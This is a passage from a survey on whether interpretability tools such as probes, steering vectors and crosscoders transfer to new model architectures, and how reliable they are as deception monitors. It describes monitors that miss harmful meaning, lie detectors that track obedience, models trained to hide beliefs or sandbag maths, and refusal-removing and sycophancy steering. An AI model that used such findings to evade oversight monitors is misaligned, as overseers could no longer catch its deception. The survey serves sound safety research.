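| MDLM | 34%, 2.32 | 90%, 2.06 | 89%, 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33%, 2.23 | 98%, 2.00 | 89%, 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35%, 3.56 | 95%, 2.56 | 85%, 2.97 |
| Dream | 31%, 3.75 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 99%, 2.21 |

Timing the steering made the text more fluent in every model, but in SEDD and LLaDA it also weakened the steering at the settings the researchers chose. At equal levels of control, timed steering gave better text in 82% of cases. Timing helped least in Dream, where the features all develop at about the same time. When the researchers steered several attributes of Dream's text at once, the timed version was less fluent (1.34 against 1.69).

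Ordinary steering vectors had mixed results. In Dream they reached 96% confidence with a fluency of 2.96, and the text was much better than either SAE method produced. In LLaDA they reached only 53% confidence, and in MDLM they raised perplexity from 46 to 309. Zhou and colleagues applied the vectors equally at every step, so it isn't clear how much good timing would have improved the results.

Monitoring a diffusion model raises a similar problem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that features in Dream's deeper layers kept changing after the model had chosen a token, especially when it filled in its most confident tokens first. This makes sense because a token's representation can draw on words the model later fills in on either side. A monitor that checked each token only once might miss a harmful meaning the sentence acquired afterwards.

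### Models that repeat their layers

Looped language models repeat some or all of their layers before producing each token. Ouro-2.6B passes activations through the same 48 layers four times. Huginn has two layers at the start, a core of four layers that it typically repeats 16 or more times, and two layers at the end.

It might seem that one could treat the loops as one very deep transformer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tried this with a tool for reading concepts from intermediate layers. The tool estimates how a small change in an early state h_early affects a later state h_late, averaged over many texts:

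J = average of ∂h_late / ∂h_early

The tool then multiplies the early activations by J and passes the result to the output head. When Wang and Reid used Ouro's final state as the later state, the tool found only punctuation in the first three loops, but when they fitted a separate map to the end of each loop, it found meaningful concepts from the second loop on.

One of Wang and Reid's test prompts was about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Ouro represented Italy in both its second and third loops, but a linear map from one to the other lost the concept. They attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the model to be able to answer at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form suited to the output head and the next loop re-encodes them in its own way.

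This also affects steering. If a researcher removes a concept during one loop of Ouro, the next loop tends to reconstruct it, so the researcher has to repeat the edit in every remaining loop. In Huginn, edits worked only within about two repetitions of the state they were meant to influence, and editing near the end was as effective as editing throughout. Wang and Reid succeeded 98% of the time when they tried to redirect a concept that Huginn had computed itself, but in 97 attempts they never got it to name a concept they had injected.

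In a looped model, a researcher may be able to fit a map at one repetition and reuse it at others. Huginn's maps for different repetitions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9991, because the loops share weights.

In an earlier study, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results while Huginn did arithmetic and found little evidence of readable step-by-step reasoning. What they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Wang and Reid's results suggest that the choice of tool may partly explain why they found so little, but the two studies used different tasks, so Huginn may also do arithmetic in a less readable way.

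*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight looped models using each model's own output head, which needs no fitting. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were final at that point, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, so the minority that change later could include the ones that matter most to a monitor. The output head also shows only the predicted word, not whether the model represents a request as harmful.

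Ouro receives the prompt once and then relies on its own activations, whereas Huginn starts from random numbers and receives the prompt again at every repetition. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise four times the size of the starting activations, Ouro produced broken or unrelated text. Noise fifty times as large barely affected Huginn and the other models that receive the prompt repeatedly. This suggests that the effect of a steering vector added only at the start would fade in those models, although a steering vector is not random noise.

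### Models that reason in vectors

Some models write out no reasoning at all. Coconut and CODI are methods for training a model to feed its final-layer vector back in as the next input, without first converting it into a word. After a few of these vectors, called *latent tokens*, the model gives its answer in ordinary text.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied both methods on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. They first checked whether the models needed their latent tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any. If a probe had found no reasoning in those tokens, that would not have been a failure of the probe, because the tokens contained little reasoning.

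The models did use their latent tokens on arithmetic problems. To read a latent token, Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed it through the output head and recorded the ten words or numbers with the highest scores. One problem was to find the total time spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the right order, matching the steps 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40.

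When the models answered correctly, the researchers found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of cases, and solutions taken from other problems in 2% to 8%. But they counted a step as complete if its starting numbers appeared in the question. The models mostly store results rather than whole equations, so when the researchers required the starting numbers to appear in the latent tokens, the share of cases with a complete correct solution fell to 65% for one of the four models and to between 8% and 17% for the others.

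Dilgren and Wiegreffe also worked out the model's solutions without knowing the correct ones in advance. They guessed which calculation might have produced each number, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the result changed as expected. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could confirm a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. They succeeded much less often when the model's answer was wrong, which may be when a monitor is most needed.

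These models learned their latent reasoning from written solutions, an unusually readable starting point. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the output head may be less useful for interpreting a model that learns to reason in vectors from the beginning. They also note that finding a solution in the latent tokens doesn't prove that the model used it.

Even in the same kind of model, reasoning may be harder to read on harder problems. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) used linear probes and several other tools on CODI while it repeatedly applied a polynomial. On short problems, the intermediate values appeared in successive latent tokens. On longer ones, the model kept only some of the later values, and on the hardest, the signs of step-by-step reasoning disappeared.

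### Telling a misplaced tool from a missing concept

Even a modest change in design can cause problems. Many current transformers are *mixtures of experts*, in which a router sends each token's activations to a few small MLPs from a set that sometimes contains more than 256. Barez and colleagues note that editing the activations in one layer can change which experts the model uses in later layers. This may make it hard for a researcher steering the model to separate the direct effect of the steering vector from the effect of switching experts.

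A misplaced tool often gives no obvious sign of failure. In Ouro, the first version of Wang and Reid's tool made the early loops look empty. In the larger Qwen model, Young's dictionary had excellent reconstruction scores, but its entries were no better than deletion. The researchers caught these problems because they had an independent check, such as a riddle with a known answer or a test that swapped one write for another. Anyone refitting a deception probe on a new architecture would need a similar check, such as a copy of the model trained to give false answers on cue. Without one, a probe might find no deception only because it was reading the wrong layer, the wrong step or somewhere other than the memory that held the information.

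## Can a fitted tool be carried from one model to another?

Researchers have carried probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders from one language model to another without collecting new concept labels. Probes usually keep most of their accuracy, while steering vectors tend to lose more of their effect. But nearly all the successful transfers are between transformers, and every one required activations from both models on the same texts. There is therefore less evidence that tools can be carried over than that they can be refitted, and little of it applies to a new architecture.

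### Two rules from one map

Suppose a researcher runs many texts through an old model A and a new model B, then fits a linear map plus a constant that predicts B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector v is a change in activations. If A's activations change from h_A to h_A + v, the prediction for B changes by

M(h_A + v) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mv

The constant cancels, so the vector to add in B is Mv.

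A probe w needs a different rule because it turns activations into a score. The researcher wants a probe on B that gives the score w would have given on A. This takes a map in the other direction, from B's activations to A's:

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

Substituting this into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The new probe is Nᵀw, the old probe w multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map N. The last term shifts every score equally, so it affects where to set the threshold but not which inputs score highest. Researchers usually fit N separately, because M has no inverse when the two models have different widths.

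For example, suppose B has the same two coordinates as A, except that the first is ten times as large. The map from A to B takes (x, y) to (10x, y), and the reverse map divides the first coordinate by ten. The vector (1, 1) then becomes (10, 1) if it is a steering vector and (0.1, 1) if it is a probe.

To check the probe, take the point (2, 3) in A, which becomes (20, 3) in B:

score in A: 1×2 + 1×3 = 5

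score in B: 0.1×20 + 1×3 = 5

If the researcher had used the steering rule for the probe, the score in B would have been 10×20 + 3 = 203, nearly all of it from the first coordinate. The opposite mistake, using the probe rule for steering, would add (0.1, 1) to B's activations. That has the same effect as adding (0.01, 1) to A's, so it barely moves the first coordinate.

The two rules agree when the map is a pure rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. That is why the quarter turn in the first section's example needed only one rule.

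A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs both. Each row of its encoder reads activations like a probe, and each column of its decoder is a direction to add, like a steering vector. Leaving out the constants, the SAE for model B is

W_enc′ = W_enc N, W_dec′ = M W_dec

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole SAEs between models in this way.

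### Probes keep more than steering vectors

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares the two rules most directly. It uses models from three families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each ordered pair of models, the researchers fitted maps between layers just below the middle of each model, using 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They then tested two concepts that they had not used to fit the maps, truthfulness (true and false answers to questions) and sentiment (positive and negative reviews).

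They compared each carried tool with one fitted on the receiving model itself. For probes, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that survived:

share kept = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

For steering, they divided the effect of the carried vector by the effect of B's own vector. To make the comparison fair, they set the strengths so that both vectors changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

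| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. A probe that keeps 81% has an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the model's own probe, and that difference can matter a lot for monitoring.

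Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, though, by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. They counted a share of at least 80% as strong and a share below 50% as weak, and in those nine cases steering kept between 50% and 80%. Of the other three, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma carried over strongly for the probe and weakly for steering, and the two sentiment cases into Qwen were strong for both. The researchers describe the gap between the probe and steering as a tendency in three models. The 12 cases also aren't independent, since each model appears in eight of them.

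The gap may also be smaller than it looks. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe near the top of the scale can lose a lot of separation between the two groups while its AUROC barely falls. The carried probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation itself, and by that measure they beat steering in nine cases instead of 11. The maps are another possible cause of the gap. They predicted 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so a better map might have preserved more of the steering effect.

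Sadeghi and Becker got a similar result when they fitted probes and steering vectors for a third concept, "unknown", which means that a model can't produce the right answer to a question. When carried over to another model, the probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance and the steering vectors kept 30% to 79%.

Probes and steering vectors failed when they were transferred with the wrong rule. All four probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule performed near chance, and steering vectors carried out of Gemma by the probe rule had almost no effect or a slightly negative one.

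The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma steered it about 70% as strongly as Gemma's own steering vector, even though they were nearly perpendicular to that vector or pointed slightly away from it (cosines of −0.02 and −0.17). Gemma's own vector seems to lie mostly along directions that have little to do with sentiment. A carried tool can therefore work without resembling one fitted directly to the new model, so comparing their directions is a poor way to check whether the carried tool works.

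### Reading a concept and changing it take different directions

Sadeghi and Becker transferred separate directions between models for reading a concept and for changing it, because even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for changing it.

For example, suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, plus a number that depends on the prompt's length. The second is the length number alone. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (1, 0), which is the obvious steering vector because it adds only what harmful prompts have. But it makes a bad probe, because the first activation varies more with length than with harmfulness. If the length number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC is only about 0.64. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the length and classifies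 every prompt correctly, but steering with it would have the side effect of making the model treat the prompt as shorter.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and Σ measures how activations vary within each group. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ, the usual steering vector. As λ shrinks, w corrects more for the variation within groups. In the example, it moves from (1, 0) towards (1, −1).

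The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. When steering truthfulness, however, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of Δμ at the same side effect. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. That gain disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. The general pattern was more stable, with the best steering directions closer to Δμ than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept across ten depths.

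In Gemma, the most extreme case, Δμ was hardly better than guessing as a probe (AUROC of 0.60 and 0.63), but it still steered the model. To both monitor and steer a new model, someone would have to carry over two directions, each by its own rule.

### Between small and large models of one family

Carrying tools over is easiest when two models come from the same developer and share a tokenizer and training data. Chen and colleagues studied three such pairs: two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. For each pair, they jointly trained two maps between the models' activations, one in each direction, with a penalty for any difference between the original activations and those mapped to the other model and back.

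The small model limited how much information could be transferred. When the researchers fed mapped activations from Gemma-2-2B into the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, the prediction loss was 39% higher than the large model's own. In the other direction, the loss was only 8% higher than the small model's own.

SAEs had the same limit, since a carried SAE can read and write only along as many independent directions as the small model has. In the Gemma pair, an SAE carried from the small model left 21% to 42% of the variance in the large model's activations unexplained. But a carried SAE was a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, starting from one cut the computation needed to reach a high level of explained variance by 30% to 50%, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps. Combining carrying over with refitting in this way may be the most practical use of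 the method for SAEs.

Probes carried over better than steering vectors. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. These worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions carried over less well.

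The researchers also checked which SAE features kept their effect on the model's predictions. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently. Among features for meaning, many carried over very well and many very badly. Deception and harmful intent are matters of meaning, so good average performance doesn't guarantee that a feature for either would carry over.

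Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed a general reason to expect such transfers. Their hypothesis is that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map plus a constant relates their activations at suitable layers. They suppose that there is a large shared space of features, and that each model stores a compressed version of it. If u(x) is the position of input x in the shared space, then

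h_A = P_A u(x) + b_A, h_B = P_B u(x) + b_B

Mapping from A to B would mean undoing A's compression and then applying B's. But compression discards information. If A is a small model that has dropped a direction the larger B keeps, no linear map can restore it, so the mapping is exact only when A has kept everything that B uses. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that mapping from a small model to a large one is harder than the reverse.

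Bello and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A vector that made a model stop refusing harmful requests had about the same effect whether they found it in that model or carried it over from the other, though they tested only 15 responses at each strength. On a larger set of multiple-choice questions about behaviour, vectors carried over to the 9-billion-parameter model usually changed its answers in similar ways to vectors found in it. The researchers left open whether vectors transfer between model families or architectures, and named differences in tokenizers as a major obstacle.

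### Between families, the layers don't line up

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) tested transfers between all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It trained a small network to predict each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the input. Earlier methods usually matched each layer to the one at the same relative depth.

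The mixtures mostly matched layers at similar relative depths, but each layer drew on several adjacent layers in the other model. Restricting each layer to a single counterpart made the match considerably worse. The learned mixtures helped most when the two models came from different families.

Because the network is nonlinear, it has no transpose for moving a probe, so Sudakov and colleagues moved the activations instead. They mapped one model's activations into the other's space and applied the other model's probe there. (With a linear map, this gives the same scores as the probe rule.) They transferred a hallucination probe, which predicts whether the model's answer to a trivia question is wrong. Its average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the models' relative sizes. Matching by relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66, so the better map improved the transfer only modestly.

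Two smaller results also suggest that transfer between model families needs a map and that the map is imperfect. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), truthfulness scores from Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B correlated at only 0.10 before alignment. A rotation improved the agreement, but it remained lower than between related models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that classifiers mostly kept their accuracy after a linear map between models, but the paper calls this alignment "task-supervised", so this is weaker evidence for transfer without labels.

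### A good match may not change behaviour

A map from one model's activations to another's can match them well and still fail when someone uses its output to influence a model. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's middle-layer activations into another's. The test was whether the translated activations for a question were closest, out of 20 candidates, to the receiving model's own activations for that question.

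| From → to | Correct question found | Output moved towards the question | Output after injecting a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → FLAN-T5 encoder | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would find the right question 5% of the time. The translation worked for the three pairs of models that generate text from left to right and failed completely for FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. This is a rare test of transfer between noticeably different designs, but it involved only one such pair, and FLAN-T5's different training objective could also explain the failure.

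For the last two columns, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the receiving model a prompt containing only "Answer:" and replaced one middle-layer activation vector with the translated one. The model then wrote up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if, in the model's own representation, the text was closer to the original question than to any of the 19 others.

Only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 had a detectable effect, with seven successes in 30 trials, and the result was barely statistically significant. Even in the successes, the output was only loosely related to the injected question. When "What is the square of 9?" was injected, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. When the question was about the wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have.

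Replacing a whole vector is more drastic than adding a steering vector to it, so the failures with Mistral don't show that ordinary steering would fail there. But they do show that finding the right match among 20 candidates is too easy a test. The same caution applies to the linear maps between Mamba and transformers from Gabriel and colleagues. The maps passed a similar test, but Gabriel and colleagues did not use them to move a probe or a steering vector.

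### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* avoids fitting a separate map by training a single SAE on two models at once. It has one list of feature activations f for each input, but each feature i has a separate direction in each model:

ĥ_A = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ, ĥ_B = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping only a few features active. Someone who has worked out what feature i means in model A can then use dᵢᴮ as the direction for the same feature in model B. If one of the two directions is close to zero, the feature belongs to only one model.

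Crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because only a limited number of features can be active at once and a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) demonstrated this bias on artificial data with known true features, where the crosscoder always learned exclusive features later than shared ones. Thasarathan and colleagues' joint dictionary for vision models had much the same bias.

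To fix this, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model. A feature in model A's part can't help reconstruct model B's activations, so training doesn't favour making it a shared feature. On the artificial data, this version found more of the truly exclusive features, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and changing its strength increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. A tool carried over from a model without such a feature would probably miss it, so a list of exclusive features could show where transferred tools are likely to fail.

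Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part of the dictionary to translate steering vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they found the closest shared features in Llama and averaged the matching directions in Qwen, giving closer features more weight. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user much as the original had made Llama do. The highest cosine similarity between the vectors and any of the dictionary's 131,072 features was 0.38, so the vectors weren't simply features already in the dictionary.

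Despite the paper's title, all these models are transformers. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared designs that differ somewhat more, an ordinary ("dense") transformer and a mixture of experts. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero, so the researchers concluded that it overestimated how much the models had in common.

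That conclusion may be wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues had trained the two models separately, so a shared feature could easily have unrelated directions in them, like the two correct probes in the first section's example. As a remedy, they forced some features to have identical directions in both models, which makes more sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy. The improved crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. Those counts still depend on the questionable assumption that a shared feature has the same direction in both models, and the researchers hadn't yet examined what the features meant.

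A standard crosscoder is also awkward to use as a monitor because it combines both models' activations to decide which features are active, so the old model has to keep running beside the new one. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by selecting the active features from only one randomly chosen model's activations in half of the training steps. It trains one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because their tokenizers differ, it compares activations only at points where all four models have read the same stretch of text.

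The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in a model's activations when only that model was running, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately and 57.4% for a crosscoder. The features were also active in similar ways across models, but training directly rewarded this similarity, so it is weak evidence that the models would have matched without that training.

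Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached further models, including some with different architectures, by training only a new encoder, decoder and constants for each. Reconstruction was nearly as good as with a dedicated SAE, and they kept using the existing feature descriptions. Most of the training is a kind of refitting, but the labels carry over, which could save much of the work for an SAE with thousands of features.

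### What a new architecture would have to provide

None of these methods lets a researcher prepare a tool before the new model exists. Building a map requires paired activations from the old and new models, and Sudakov and colleagues' method requires a new map for every pair. Anyone who has the new model's activations can usually refit a probe, so carrying one over is worthwhile mainly when labelled examples are scarce or too dangerous to collect. In those cases it is also hard to check whether the carried probe works.

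There is very little evidence beyond standard transformers. Sadeghi and Becker's transfers may provide some, because smaller Qwen3.5 models are hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet, and the Qwen3.5-9B they used may be one too. Probes carried into or out of Qwen kept 81% to 91%, close to the 86% to 91% between Llama and Gemma, and steering vectors carried into Qwen did better than most. If Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid, these results are encouraging, but it would still have attention layers, and Sadeghi and Becker didn't set out to test the effect of architecture.

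A cleaner experiment would repeat their comparison on a transformer and a purely recurrent model, such as Pythia and Mamba, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. A map between the two models' residual streams would still leave out the recurrent state, which has no obvious counterpart in a transformer's cache.

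## Does convergence justify relying on these tools for safety?

Convergence justifies trying probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on a new architecture, but not trusting them there without testing. The biggest weakness in the argument for relying on them is that deception probes often stop working in unfamiliar situations even on an ordinary transformer. They would have the same problem on a new architecture even if it represented everything exactly as a transformer does.

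### From similarity to a working monitor

Someone who trusts a monitor on a new architecture because networks converge has to accept five claims:

1. The new network's representations are similar overall to those of networks that researchers have studied.
2. The concept the monitor needs, such as deceiving an overseer, is part of what the networks share.
3. A linear probe can read the concept.
4. The model uses what the probe reads when it acts.
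5. The probe still works in situations unlike those in its training data.

If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a one in three chance that all five were true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, but the example shows that an argument can probably be wrong even when each of its steps is likely to be right.

Refitting a probe to a new model removes the need to assume that the model resembles others. Testing the refitted probe on known cases of deception shows directly whether the model represents deception in a form the probe can read.

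There is decent evidence that language models with a residual stream learn similar representations overall when trained on ordinary text. But a high similarity score may reflect only a small part of a network. Bertram and colleagues compared small groups of neurons with the full population in recordings from mouse retinas and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring every similarity measure they tried close to its maximum. Neurons that respond to something rare and important could be among the other 95% and have almost no effect on the score.

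### Is deception part of what networks share?

Studies of convergence mostly compare networks on photographs, captions, encyclopedia articles and general questions, where a model has no overseer to deceive. A concept that never comes up in the test inputs can't affect the similarity score, and one that comes up but accounts for little of the variance in the activations barely affects it, as in the earlier example where CKA was near-perfect without the concept.

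Novels and court reports are full of lies, so any model trained on such text probably represents one person deceiving another. A monitor must detect something narrower, a state that is active when the model itself is deceiving someone. The model might reuse the general concept for this, or the state might come from later training, when developers teach the model to act as an assistant. That training could differ between two models that learned from nearly the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken list features exclusive to one model, including censorship and refusals over copyright, which suggests that later training does produce such differences.

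"Deception" may also be several concepts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the choice of training data or layer. The best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. If a model represents a fabricated fact differently from a deliberate omission, two networks could share one representation and not the other.

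### Probes that detect obedience

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of deception probes in new settings, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They took eight kinds of linear probe from earlier work and fitted them on three models, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemma. They then asked each model about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as a normal assistant and once while it played a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the character's answer as a lie because the model had answered correctly as a normal assistant.

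Most of the probes at first scored AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting only that instruction. The researchers then placed both answers after the same instruction and tested the probes again.

They also built a test in which the true answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one the researchers designed. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rate true answers as less truthful than false ones.

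| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

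Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the formatting test. The eighth scored 0.956 there but only 0.196 on the first test. Many of these probes seem to partly detect whether the model is following instructions, which usually goes together with honesty in their training data.

Better data largely fixed this. To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that a model can only answer truthfully by disobeying its instructions. The probe scored at least 0.900 on the character tests in all three models. Its perfect score on the formatting test is less impressive, as they acknowledge, because they designed its training data to remove that confusion. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction. They couldn't explain this failure,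 which must come from some other confusion.

Nearly all the earlier probes failed the arithmetic test, which avoids a possible objection to the flat-earther example. A model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs would be right to rate the character's answer as sincere.

Testing a probe on new subjects is not enough either. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about science or history. All the lies came from one role-play template and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the paper warns that the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than the lies.

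These failures happened on the same model the researchers had fitted the probe on. Similarity between networks can't fix a probe that tracks obedience, because an accurate map to a new model would carry over the obedience direction.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

A model that has learned to hide something may also differ from one that lies on request. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two cases in *Did you lie?*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute. To test lying on request, they asked 31 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) trivia questions, with varied prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. The models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors they tested worked better on more capable models.

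They then trained 13 models to hide something. One kind acts as though the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. For example, it translates "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine verb form. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics problems in English.

Cooney and colleagues checked that the models held the hidden beliefs, because a model trained to repeat a falsehood might do so without believing it. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, and tested whether the belief affected new tasks. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of new cases, depending on the base model. In seven families of existing models trained to deceive, the researchers found little evidence of hidden beliefs, so some earlier tests of lie detectors may have used models that weren't lying.

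They fitted each detector separately on every model. The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't use the model's written reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lying on request | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, lying on request | AUROC, trained to lie |
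|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe has the best balanced accuracy on the models trained to lie, but its AUROC is the same as the other probe's. This means the two ranked answers about equally well, and the difference in balanced accuracy probably comes mostly from their thresholds. A detector can rank answers fairly well and still be almost useless at its chosen threshold.

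To find out why the detectors got worse, Cooney and colleagues gave a copy of the model without the extra training written instructions to keep the gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe still worked well on this copy (0.85), so the extra training seems to have caused its decline. The other two detectors did poorly even on this copy, which suggests that this kind of lie was already too different from their training examples.

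A language model that read the other model's written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the comparison favours this method because the researchers kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors help as one auditing tool among several, even if they detect something that merely correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. The results still allow for the weak hope but fall far short of what the strong one requires.

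Some earlier results were also too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A monitor can detect deception by reading a direction the model doesn't use, as long as that direction correlates with deception. But the correlation is more likely to break in a new situation than if the model did use the direction, and steering along it may have no effect.

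*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it don't always occur together. It compares this with Galeone and colleagues' finding that the direction for whether a model recognised a subject was at right angles to the one for refusing to answer questions about it.

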